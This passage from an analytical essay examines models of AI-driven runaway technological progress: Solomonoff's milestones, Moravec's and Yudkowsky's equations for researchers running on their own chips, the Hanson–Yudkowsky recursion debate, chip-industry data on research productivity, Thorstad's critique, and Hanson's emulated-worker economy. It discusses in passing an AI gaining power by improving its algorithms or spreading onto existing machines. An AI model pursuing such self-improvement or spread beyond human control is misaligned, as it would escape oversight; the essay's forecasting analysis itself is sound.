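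On these figures, the thousandfold improvement that was expected to start the process in 2025 had happened by about 2000. The total improvement needed for Milestone G, nearly ten-millionfold from 1985, has probably happened too, but the artificial community did not appear with it.

His estimate for the brain may be partly responsible. Ten million dollars bought two-thirds of a Cray X-MP. If that much hardware equals one brain, a single Nvidia H100 chip, which cost about $26,000 in 2025, equals several hundred thousand brains, or dozens of computer science communities. Solomonoff expected large parallel machines to compute much more cheaply than machines like the Cray, so he may have assumed a far more powerful brain, but the gap is very large.

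The other missing ingredient was software. Solomonoff anticipated this and called Milestone B, a general theory of problem solving, the most critical bottleneck. He thought it would most likely take 2 to 25 years. Self-improving machines and machines that could read English would follow five or ten years later, and Milestone E a few years after that. The late end of this range puts Milestone E in the early to middle 2020s. Language models can now read almost any English text and use what is in it, though they did not come from a general theory of the kind he expected. He based his 2025 date for the start of the clock on hardware, but it looks much better as a guess about software.

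Spending has also grown beyond what Solomonoff's model assumed. His ten million dollars a year is roughly $30 million in 2025 dollars, while buyers spent nearly $200 billion in 2025 on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks. Most of those chips do work other than computer science research, so it would be wrong to use the whole sum as R in his equation.

The price of AI work has fallen faster than the price of chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has dropped five- to tenfold a year, which means halving about every four or five months. Better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces all contributed. If the cost of research by AI fell as quickly, a fixed budget could add artificial researchers far faster than Solomonoff supposed. But a lower price for the same test score does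 not necessarily mean a lower price for the same research.

Solomonoff later became more confident. In his abstract for a talk called "Machine Learning – Past and Future", he put the halving time at about 18 months and wrote that he would be "much surprised" if the singularity took as much as 20 years. *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, the page where the abstract appears, dates it to 2003. *Ray Solomonoff*, a bibliography from Royal Holloway, the London college where he was a visiting professor, places the talk at a Dartmouth anniversary conference in July 2006, but the 20 years have passed on either date.

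According to the abstract, the approach to the singularity would also begin with AI playing a significant part in shortening the 18-month halving time. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Through 2025, then, any help that AI gave chip designers had not clearly shortened the halving time, though it may have offset some of the growing difficulty of improving chips.

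## Chip designers who run on their own chips

In Solomonoff's model, research accelerates because the number of researchers grows. In two later texts, the researchers themselves speed up with every improvement, and both lead to the same differential equation. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote the first in 1999. Yudkowsky published the second in 2008, during a long online debate with Hanson about how quickly an AI could improve itself.

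### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used two quantities: W, which stands for "world knowledge", and V, the speed and memory of computers. (Vinge is Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the word "singularity".) He assumed that every fixed addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. In units that avoid constants,

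V = exp(W)

where exp(W) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power W.

If a constant number of humans add to knowledge at a steady pace, then W = t and V = exp(t), which is the familiar Moore's law. If computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their speed, then

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

and the solution is V = −1/t. Here time runs from negative values up to zero, where V becomes infinite. Speed is 1 when one unit of time remains, 10 when a tenth of a unit remains, and 1,000 when a thousandth remains. Each time the remaining time halves, speed doubles, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series.

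Moravec thought a mixture of the two cases was the most realistic. Humans keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. This equation also has a limit point. If humans working alone would double computer speed every D years, and computers at first contribute 1% as much to research as humans do, the computers catch up with the humans after about 5.7D years and reach the limit D years later. If D is two years, they catch up after a little over eleven years and reach the limit two years after that.

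Without help from computers, Moore's law would take about thirteen years to produce the same hundredfold gain in speed. For most of the handover, the curves with and without that help would be hard to tell apart. A long record of steady doubling therefore neither rules out nor supports this kind of feedback.

### How much feedback is enough

Moravec called the assumption that V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". He had in mind innovations that multiply one another's effects. A better algorithm might need half the computation for the same result, a better processor layout might double the computation done by the same number of gates (a chip's basic logic circuits), and a better circuit technology might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together these would make computing eight times as powerful. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and a growing store of knowledge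 may take more computation to search.

He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. When speed was proportional to knowledge (V = W), growth was exponential and there was no limit point. When speed was proportional to the square of knowledge, the limit point returned, which surprised him. The square is a fairly plausible assumption, since it would follow if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

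In 1999 he found the cases in between too hard to analyse. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved them using a single quantity x, which starts at 1 and drives its own growth:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

The solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. As long as the exponent in the growth equation is above 1, however slightly, x becomes infinite at a finite time, though that time may be very far off.

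The table compares several cases. One unit of time is how long x would take to double if it kept adding the same amount as at the start.

| Growth equation | Limit point | Time for x to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = x² | 1 | just under 1 |
| dx/dt = x^1.1 | 10 | 7.5 |
| dx/dt = x^1.01 | 100 | 12.9 |
| dx/dt = x (exponential) | none | 13.8 |
| dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) | none | 2.7 |

The presence of a limit point is a poor guide to the speed of progress. With an exponent of 1.01, x grows a millionfold only slightly sooner than under ordinary exponential growth, and the limit is then still 87 units away. The equation in the last row, which Moravec also solved, has no limit point, yet x grows a millionfold almost three times as quickly as with an exponent of 1.1.

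Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" describes growth like that in the last row. In Sandberg's account, a technology attracts more resources as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. A forecaster can therefore expect extremely fast progress while denying that there is any limit point.

Sandberg also discusses, and rejects, an argument by economists that the exponent must be exactly 1. They rule out exponents above 1 because knowledge cannot become infinite in a finite time, and exponents below 1 because these imply that knowledge began from nothing at a definite date. Moravec's solution supports Sandberg, because an exponent of 1.01 gives nearly the same growth as an exponent of 1 for a very long time. The eventual infinity is therefore no reason to prefer exactly 1.

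### Yudkowsky's uploaded engineers

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, everyone is an upload, a human mind that runs as software, including the chip designers, the customers who buy the chips, and the investors who pay for the factories. Yudkowsky also supposes that robots give the uploads faster and faster hands and eyes, and that chip-making has not yet reached any physical limit.

He starts from a research curve, R, which gives the speed of computers after a certain amount of time spent on research. For human researchers he writes Moore's law as s = R(t) = e^t, leaving out the constants. The uploads reach the same speed after the same amount of subjective time, so for them s = R(y). But the speed of their computers is also the rate at which they live through subjective time, dy/dt. Putting these together gives

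dy/dt = R(y) = e^y

and the solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is the calendar date of the limit. The uploads' speed is 1/(C − t), which is Moravec's −1/t with the limit at C instead of zero.

To get a date, the constants have to go back in. If computing speed doubles every D subjective years and the uploads start at human speed, then

dy/dt = 2^(y/D)

so a subjective year takes less and less calendar time as y grows. Adding up the shrinking years gives

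t = (D/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−y/D))

where ln 2 is about 0.693. As y increases, t approaches D/ln 2, or about 1.44D. The limit is 1.44 calendar years away if a doubling takes one subjective year, 26 months away if it takes eighteen subjective months, and 2.9 years away if it takes two subjective years.

The stepwise sum of 1996 gives 2D because the researchers' speed changes only when a doubling is complete. In the differential equation, every small improvement speeds them up immediately. Their speed rises from 1 to 2 during the first doubling and averages about 1.39, so they get through D subjective years in 0.72D calendar years. Every later doubling is shorter than its stepwise counterpart in the same proportion.

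Yudkowsky's essay mixes the two versions. It gives the equation's solution as eighteen months for the first doubling and nine for the second, but the correct solution is thirteen and six and a half. New chips come in generations, and someone has to install them, so the stepwise figures of eighteen and nine are probably closer to what would happen. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about D.

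### Using computers and running on them

Sullivan had pointed out that human engineers already use computers to design chips. Yudkowsky thought this was not enough for runaway growth, and explained why with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. If the friend spends the $500, his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. To make it grow exponentially, he has to reinvest the payments, then the payments on those, and so on.

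Yudkowsky tests for such a loop by imagining that $10,000 falls from the sky. The money makes a lasting difference to someone who invests half of whatever he finds, but not to someone who buys one $100 bond a year however much he finds.

He then applied the test to Intel. He asked how much progress would slow if the company's engineers had only computers from 1998, ten years old when he wrote, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how to make them. He guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to about nineteen with the older computers and about seventeen with the newer ones.

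A similar gift makes an enormous difference for the uploads. Yudkowsky imagines giving them chips six doublings ahead of their own, without the knowledge of how to build them. The uploads might notice only that the planets had slowed down in the sky, but an outside observer would see growth 64 times as fast. If a doubling takes eighteen subjective months, the uploads need nine subjective years to learn to make such chips themselves. That takes 51 calendar days with the gift, compared with a little over two calendar years for uploads that start at human speed without it.

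Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from anyone who had. Jed, a commenter who had worked there, replied that more computing power did speed up progress and the relationship was probably close to linear. The slowest paths through a chip's circuits limit its speed, and engineers rely on physical simulations to find and fix them. Better simulations allow smaller safety margins, and their quality usually depends on the computing power available. Intel generally could not use clusters of older machines instead, because few people could write software that ran well on many processors at once.

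Jed estimated that with computers from ten years ahead, Intel could go through its design cycles hundreds of times faster. But he assumed no speedup in developing the manufacturing process, which determines how many transistors fit on a chip, because much of that work is physical experiments. He called this assumption very conservative and pointed out that he had never been a process designer. His reply is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's guess for chip design, but much weaker evidence about the growth in transistor numbers.

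Tim Tyler, the commenter whose view Yudkowsky was trying to refute, thought the test wrongly left out people outside Intel. Intel's chips also help those people write the software Intel uses, design the rest of its equipment and put useful information on the internet. This is a fair criticism, because Yudkowsky gives better chips to the uploads' whole economy but to only one company in the human economy.

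If the rate of progress had simply been proportional to computing power, the doubling time in Moore's law would have shrunk to almost nothing long ago, even with human engineers. Jed's explanation was that chips had become hundreds of times more complex as well as faster. Simulating them used up the extra computing power, so design cycles stayed about the same length.

Suppose each new generation of chips doubles computing speed and takes three calendar months to simulate on the generation before. The simulation would take three months however fast the uploads thought, because it would run on the same chips. Unless they could spread it over more machines or find a way to do it with less computation, computing speed could not double more than four times a year.

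### Stalls and slow hands

Yudkowsky's method works for any research curve, including one in which Moore's law falters. He imagines that chip-making stalls in 2020 and human engineers need ten years to find the next breakthrough. The uploads would also need ten years, measured in subjective time. If they started at human speed in 2008 and doubled their speed every eighteen subjective months, they would be running 256 times as fast as humans when they reached 2020 on their own subjective calendar, so the stall would last two weeks of calendar time.

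The same obstacle would delay the designers much longer if it came earlier. It would delay them ten calendar years at the start, or five after one doubling. A forecast of how long the process takes therefore depends far more on the difficulty of the first few doublings than on the difficulty of later ones.

This applies only to obstacles the uploads can overcome by thinking. If progress depends on experiments and the instruments are slow, Yudkowsky replaces R with a curve for the improvement of sensors and manipulators. Suppose instruments double in speed every six years of use, measured in their own sped-up time. The limit is then about 8.7 calendar years away, however quickly the chips improve.

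In 2013, Yudkowsky noted that sensors and manipulators had been improving more slowly than computers, so fast-thinking researchers would soon be waiting for clumsy robotic hands. The effect would vary between fields. Thinking twice as fast might do little for astronomers, who would still have to wait for telescope time, but mathematicians need little except time to think.

He also argued that most research is limited by thought, because most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep. They would be unlikely to close if their instruments were the scarce resource. But chip factories run day and night, so by this test they are limited by equipment.

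Yudkowsky expected investment to move towards whatever was slowest. There is little reason to build much faster hands while human brains run at a fixed speed, but that would change if thinking sped up. He accepted, though, that building new instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so progress might still be slow after the money had moved.

### The dispute over "recursion"

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted an exchange from the comments under the 2008 essay. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was using "recursion" in two senses. If it meant accelerating growth, Yudkowsky still had to show that sped-up researchers would produce it. If it meant a loop in which each factor helps the next to grow, some such loops do not accelerate. Hanson also called the model "extremely stark" and said it left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

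Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. Adding a recursion means replacing y = F(t), in which progress depends on time, with dy/dt = F(y), in which the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. The result does not have to be explosive. He wrote that if F is flat, progress can get stuck for a billion years.

Hanson objected that on this definition a system either has a recursion or does not, so Yudkowsky could not also call Douglas Engelbart "not recursive enough". Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools to help it build better tools. Hanson had used the team as an example of a self-improving project that never came close to taking over the world. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips" and that the tools had not made his engineers fast enough to keep the improvements coming.

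Yudkowsky then proposed to settle such cases by asking whether much more or much less computing power would change the system's progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson replied that he did not know where Yudkowsky drew the line between the two, or how to draw it in a realistic model.

Under Moravec's 2003 equation, the difference between using computers and running on them is one of degree, though it is very large. Ten years of Moore's law makes chips about a hundred times as fast. Yudkowsky guesses that giving such chips to Intel would raise its pace by about 6%, from a doubling every eighteen months to one every seventeen. If the effect follows a power law, n is about 81 and the limit is about 175 years away. For the uploads, chips a hundred times as fast make progress a hundred times as fast, so n is 1 and the limit is 26 months away.

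Hanson was right on the more important point. Yudkowsky's rewriting shows what would happen if progress depended only on subjective time, but it cannot show that this would be true of any real AI. His reply to Hanson clarified the definition but gave no such evidence.

### What Yudkowsky claimed for the model

Yudkowsky called the upload scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He could not say how a whole civilisation would end up running on its own chips. If one did, its members could also make more copies of themselves as computing became cheaper, as Hanson expected, or pay extra to run faster. Above all, someone would try to make the uploads more intelligent, and the improved uploads would then try to improve themselves further.

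The model leaves out this last possibility, which Yudkowsky thought was the most interesting part of the subject. He pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's, but a chimpanzee cannot do in four years what a human can do in one.

He restated the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he cited Moravec's 1999 note and again gave the stepwise version, in which the doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. He offered these figures only to illustrate his claim that researchers who could use their results to speed up their own thinking would beat the old Moore's law by a wide margin.

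By then, he no longer expected faster chips to matter much. New chip factories take a long time to build, and an AI would probably gain more, and sooner, by improving its own algorithms or spreading onto existing machines.

Yudkowsky still defended the logic of the argument against Kurzweil, who had seemed to suggest that rising difficulty would cancel out the extra speed. He replied that any smooth curve of rising difficulty that prevented an explosion would also imply, wrongly, that human engineers should have made less than exponential progress. He added that it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as AIs started doing the research.

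Moravec's equations support this reply if the amount of research done each year has stayed constant. In that case, human engineers could have achieved exponential growth only on a research curve far steeper than V = W², and V = W² is already steep enough to produce a limit point.

But in the same paper, Yudkowsky noted that Intel had invested exponentially more researcher-hours and money, even after inflation, in successive generations of chips. If the chip industry needed that growth to keep Moore's law going, a fixed population of uploads would need more subjective time for each doubling than for the one before.

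## What the history of chip-making shows

Research budgets kept growing at other chip companies besides Intel. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density kept doubling about every two years, so the researcher-years behind each doubling rose by the same factor, which means D was not constant in the industry that inspired the doubling claim.

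This sounds like a refutation, but Yudkowsky's series still reaches a limit point if each doubling is only slightly harder than the last.

### How the economists counted researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, started from research spending because nobody keeps a list of the people who work on Moore's law. They collected figures for more than 35 multinational companies, mostly from a database of company accounts. They counted all of the research spending at specialists such as Intel. For conglomerates such as IBM, AT&T and Toshiba, they multiplied research spending by the share of the company's patents that were for semiconductors. For a narrower measure, they applied the patent share to every company.

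They then divided the spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so "researchers" here means spending measured in salaries. If that wage is $100,000, a research budget of $200 million counts as 2,000 researchers, even if some of the money paid for laboratory equipment.

The estimated increase in research effort depends on the wage used to calculate it. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so the pay of an equally good researcher may have risen faster than average graduate pay. To allow for this, the economists added one percentage point a year to wage growth. With that adjustment, research productivity, the rate of improvement per researcher, fell by 5.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, and total effort rose about twelvefold. When they used national income per person instead of wages, effort rose about elevenfold. The increase was therefore probably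 more than tenfold, but 18 is not a precise figure.

### When harder doublings still come faster

The returns parameter, r, is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of the total research effort spent on it. If C is computing power and E is all the effort so far, then

C is proportional to E^r.

If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes computers four times as powerful. In general, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of C, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.

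Now suppose that the researchers run on the computers they improve and put all of the extra speed into research. After each doubling they work twice as fast, so the calendar time for a doubling, compared with the one before, is

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1, and the doublings speed up towards a limit point. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

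From 1971 to 2014 is 43 years, or about 21.5 doublings at two years each. An eighteenfold rise spread evenly over 21.5 doublings is about 14% per doubling. At that rate, total effort doubles about once for every five doublings of the chips, so r is about 5. Each interval in Yudkowsky's series would then be 57% as long as the one before instead of 50%, and the sum becomes

D ÷ (1 − 0.57) = about 2.3D

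instead of 2D. With D at two years, the limit point moves from four years away to about four years and eight months. If the speed rises smoothly instead of in steps, the limit moves from 1.44D to about 1.67D. The lower estimates of research effort make r about 6 and still put the stepwise limit at about 2.3D.

The limit point would disappear only if the effort per doubling doubled each time. Over 21.5 doublings, that effort would have risen about three millionfold, but it rose eighteenfold.

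Chips are unusual in this respect. The same economists measured research productivity in other fields, and their results imply very different values of r.

| What the research improved | Yearly fall in research productivity | Effort per doubling compared with the one before | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 5.8% | 1.1 times | 5 to 6 |
| Productivity of the semiconductor industry, 1975–2011 | 4.6% | 1.2 times | about 3 |
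| Productivity of US farming, 1970–2007 | 2.7% | 3 times | 0.6 |
| Productivity of the US economy, 1930–2015 | 4.1% | nearly 6 times | 0.4 |

The yearly falls are broadly similar, but chip density doubled more than twenty times, while farm and economy-wide productivity rose far more slowly, so the loss per doubling is small for chips and large for the other two. If AI designers faced a problem that behaved like farming, each doubling would take about one and a half times as long as the last, even if their speed doubled every time.

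### What the eighteenfold rise does change

The limit is 2.3D away, with D about two years, only if the AIs start with the research capacity the whole industry had when the measurements ended. A research community the size of 1971's would need 36 years for its first doubling at 2014's level of difficulty, and its limit would be 84 years away. The rise in research effort has hardly affected how sharply the series accelerates, but it has greatly increased the work needed for the first doubling.

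It also weakens any forecast that extends the calendar version of Moore's law without accounting for who will do the research. If human research effort had stopped growing in 2014 and difficulty had kept rising by 14% per doubling, the next ten doublings would have taken about 39 years instead of 20.

The 14% figure could be too high or too low for AI researchers. It could be too high because large teams waste effort, so 18 times as many people may not get 18 times as much done. If output rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, the useful work the industry needed for each doubling rose about fourfold in total, or 7% from one doubling to the next. In that case, a fixed group of researchers who thought faster would face the 7% increase.

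Sullivan points out, however, that chip designers' computers were improving the whole time. Dividing research budgets by wages does not capture this, because a dollar spent on computing bought far more in 2014 than in 1971. Suppose that doubling the power of the designers' computers raised their output by 41%, that doubling the number of designers did the same, and that doing both doubled it. The observed pace would then imply that each doubling of computing power was about 51% harder than the last, with better computers making up most of the difference. AIs whose thinking and tools sped up together would still reach a limit point, but after about 4.1D. This correction could therefore matter more than the eighteenfold rise. Nobody has measured it, although Jed's account of how Intel relied on simulations suggests that it is not small.

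### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad draws a much more sceptical conclusion from the same eighteenfold figure. He argues against the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks that claims of such fast growth need very strong evidence and that their defenders have not supplied it.

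Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, because the easiest discoveries are made first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Giving the work to AIs does not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

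He is right that AIs would face the same diminishing returns, but they would also get faster with each doubling. If each doubling takes 14% more work than the last, then after twenty doublings the next one takes about 15 times as much work as the first, while researchers who run on the chips are working a million times as fast. Diminishing returns rule out a speed explosion only if they are steep enough to push r below 1, and in chip-making they did not come close.

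Thorstad also uses the figure against Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculates how fast an AI's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement. He imagines a system that doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, a rate he says is roughly in line with Moore's law and progress in software. Recalcitrance must then have fallen in inverse proportion to the system's capacity. Under Bostrom's equation, the system's intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after it starts supplying the effort itself.

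Thorstad correctly replies that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, so Bostrom's example needs changing. But Thorstad then concludes that hardware's recalcitrance has been increasing, which doesn't follow, because recalcitrance is effort per unit, not per doubling. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds a thousand times as many units as going from 1 to 2. Chip density rose about three millionfold between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling at the end of the period added about three million times as much density as one at the beginning, for 18 times the effort. The effort per unit therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000, which is still enough for a limit point in Bostrom's equation. In Moravec's notation, the growth exponent drops from 2 to about 1.8.

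Thorstad's other reply to Bostrom is stronger. The best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about a 33-million-fold increase, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration.

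How much this slows progress depends on how the extra computing power is used. A speed explosion only requires the AIs to think faster. If the extra power instead goes into making them smarter, the gain in research output per doubling could be well below 100%. Each doubling is 14% harder than the last, so progress still accelerates if each one makes the AIs more than 14% better at chip research. That threshold is fairly low, but the AIs would have to exceed it with every doubling.

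Performance scales do not settle this question. Chess ratings are built so that every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. There is no agreed scale for performance in chip research.

A more modest version of the hypothesis is easier to defend. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, describes the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. A few quick doublings might fit that description even if nothing became orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human.

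### Whether the old returns still hold

An r of 5 is an average over 43 years and may not last. Thorstad criticises Chalmers for inferring long-run growth from a single favourable moment in the history of computing. He compares this to a 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to an infinite population by 2026, when in fact growth slowed. A milder form of the same objection applies to extrapolating from the chip record.

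There are obvious reasons to expect progress in chip-making to slow down too. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new factories cost billions of dollars. Many of the forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others thought it already had.

Recent progress in density supports him. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation in the last quarter of 2025. It described the new chips as more than 15% denser than the version of the previous generation it introduced two years earlier. At 15% every two years, density takes about ten years to double. Computation per dollar has kept growing much faster. Epoch AI estimates that it still doubles every 1.7 years for AI chips, because designers have also gained from simpler arithmetic, specialised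 circuits and larger packages of chips.

So D may now be two years or ten, depending on what is doubling. If AIs took over density research at its current pace and r stayed at 5, the limit would be about 23 years away. If r has also fallen below 1, progress would not accelerate and there would be no limit.

### Factories, wafers and tests

The formula for r also assumes that all of the work speeds up when the researchers do. Thorstad lists mining, building factories, making factory equipment and generating power among the things that would slow hardware progress. He accepts that people might speed these up, but not that all of them will become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

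Chip-making involves long waits even when everything goes well. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps, many of them repeated for each layer of the circuit. A wafer of advanced chips typically spends about three months in the factory before testing and packaging. A new factory takes years to build and bring into production. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

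Suppose D is one year and the AIs have to wait three months for new chips after every doubling. The thinking takes 12 months for the first doubling, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. By the third doubling, the AIs spend as long waiting as thinking. Ten doublings take about 4.5 years instead of two. From then on, computing power doubles about every three months, which is sixteenfold growth each year, but the dates of the doublings have no limit point.

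| Wait after each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Eventual pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | Limit point |
| 3 months | 4.5 years | One doubling every 3 months |
| 1 year | 12 years | One doubling a year |
| 3.5 years | 37 years | One doubling every 3.5 years |

If each doubling is also 14% harder than the last, the three-month case takes 4.8 years instead of 4.5. The wait has a much larger effect than the eighteenfold rise in research effort.

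The bottom row is slower than Moore's law under human engineers, who needed only 20 years for ten doublings. They kept up this pace even though factories take years to build, because the industry prepares several generations at once. A factory can go up while engineers are still working out the process it will use, so its construction time shouldn't simply be added to every doubling.

AI designers could also work ahead. In the three-month example, suppose they start on the next generation immediately, at their old speed, while the factory makes the previous one. They would have chips ten doublings better after just under three years. Toward the end, they finish several designs before the factory can deliver the first, so they could skip generations. There is still no finite limit point, but doublings can come faster than one every three months.

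Whether engineers who thought faster could still double computing power every subjective year depends on how much they can learn without making anything. Engineers developing a new manufacturing process run trial wafers, measure what went wrong, change the process and try again. If a doubling needed four three-month rounds of trials, each dependent on the one before, it would take at least a year however fast anyone thought. Factories can rush important wafers, since ordinary ones spend much of their time queuing, and better simulations might replace some trials. But a simulation has to be accurate for materials and structures nobody has yet built, and only experiments can confirm that it is.

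### Why clock speeds stalled

Even when new chips arrive on time, they may not make anyone running on them think faster. A processor works in steps set by its clock. The clock in Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ticked about 740,000 times a second. By late 2004 the company was selling a processor whose clock ticked 3.8 billion times a second, about twelve doublings in 33 years. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors could briefly reach a little over 6 billion, less than one further doubling.

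The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge switching takes at a given voltage), to the square of the voltage, and to how often it switches. For decades, engineers could shrink a transistor to 70% of its former width, cut the voltage and capacitance to 70% as well, and run it about 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then used half as much power and took up half as much space, so the heat from each square millimetre stayed the same.

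In the mid-2000s this stopped working. Transistors leak current when the voltage at which they switch on gets too low, so engineers could no longer keep lowering it. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else changes as before, each smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the space, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Manufacturers therefore mostly held clock speeds steady and used the extra transistors to add more processors side by side. Graphics chips, which now run most AI, take this much further, with thousands of small arithmetic units working at once.

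Serial speed still improved somewhat, because designers found ways to get more done in each clock cycle. But the r of 5 is for density, and after 2004 greater density mainly allowed more parallel work. That makes it poor evidence for the 1996 series, in which every doubling makes each AI think twice as fast. It fits Solomonoff's model better, because in that model cheaper computing pays for more researchers.

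In that model, steps that have to happen in order cause the same kind of delay as a slow factory. Suppose D is one year, with nine months of work that can be divided freely among copies and three months of thinking that has to happen in order. If the number of copies doubles each time but none gets faster, ten doublings take about four years even with instant factories, and the pace settles at one doubling every three months.

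## Hanson's economy of emulated workers

Between 1994 and 2016, Robin Hanson developed the most detailed account of a society of very fast minds. Such a society's economy could double in size every month and still seem, to its own workers, to grow more slowly than ours does to us.

Hanson's workers are emulations, or "ems". To make one, engineers would scan a particular person's brain to record its cells and connections, then build a computer model that processes signals the same way. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. The em would have the skills and habits of the person scanned, and its owner could copy it like any other file. Yudkowsky's uploaded chip engineers are also ems, but Hanson asks what ems would cost to run and who would pay.

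### The price of speed

An em's hardware should cost roughly in proportion to the em's speed. A brain has billions of slow neurons working at once, so one fast circuit can simulate many of them in turn. To double the em's speed, its owner buys twice as many circuits and has each circuit simulate half as many neurons.

This works until there are no more neurons to share out. *Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, estimates the limit. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest known circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If simulating one firing takes 10,000 switching steps, an em can run about a million times as fast as a human before speed gets disproportionately expensive. Energy and cooling could lower the limit.

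Above the limit, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost, according to Hanson's blog post *Fast Em Bosses*. Slowing an em down also stops saving money at some point. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an em's speed halves the computation it needs, but it still needs the same amount of memory.

Between these extremes, an em running at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson calls a kilo-em, costs about as much as 1,000 ems running at human speed. Either option provides 1,000 researcher-years per calendar year, so an employer has to choose on grounds other than cost or the amount of work.

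Employers would pay for faster ems mainly to make coordination easier. A fast em that does two jobs does not need meetings with a colleague, but it is probably less skilled at each job and loses time switching between them. Hanson thinks this tradeoff is most worthwhile in design and management. A company might have one very fast em write an entire large program, or fill its top thousand management posts with a single em. Employers would also pay for speed when they are racing a competitor, or when a project would otherwise take much of the economy's doubling time.

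### Bodies, tools and distance

Extra speed is worth little to a worker whose tools can't keep up. Human limbs take a fraction of a second to swing, and human brains react about that fast. Smaller bodies move faster, so a fast em needs a small body to match its mind. The 1994 essay describes an em 7 millimetres tall that thinks and moves about 260 times as fast as a human and gives off enough heat to glow. Hanson (2016) calculates in *The Age of Em* that the matching body for a kilo-em is about a millimetre tall.

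Full-sized machinery is much too slow for a kilo-em. If a crane takes ten seconds to swing round, the kilo-em operating it waits nearly three subjective hours. Hanson therefore expects ems that run physical equipment to think at whatever speed suits the equipment. He also expects most ems in the early years to work alongside humans and use processes designed for human speed, so running much faster would not be worth the money.

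Distance also becomes a problem. Kilo-ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other. A signal makes the round trip over that distance in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. Between London and New York, a reply would take at least 37 subjective seconds or so. Ems a million times as fast as humans would have to be within 15 metres of each other. Ems farther apart could still exchange the equivalent of letters, as scientists did for centuries, but a worldwide research community would lose easy conversation as its members sped up. *Variations*, another chapter of the book, suggests that typical em speeds might slowly fall as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

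### Two growth models from 1998

Hanson's growth models start with investment. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asks what would make the whole economy grow explosively. With his standard assumption about people's attitude to risk, his equations combine into

g = (px − n)/(1 − x)

where g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, p is the rate at which people discount the future (about 3% a year), and n is population growth (1.4% a year at the time). The remaining quantity, x, is the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the share of an investment's returns that the investor keeps.

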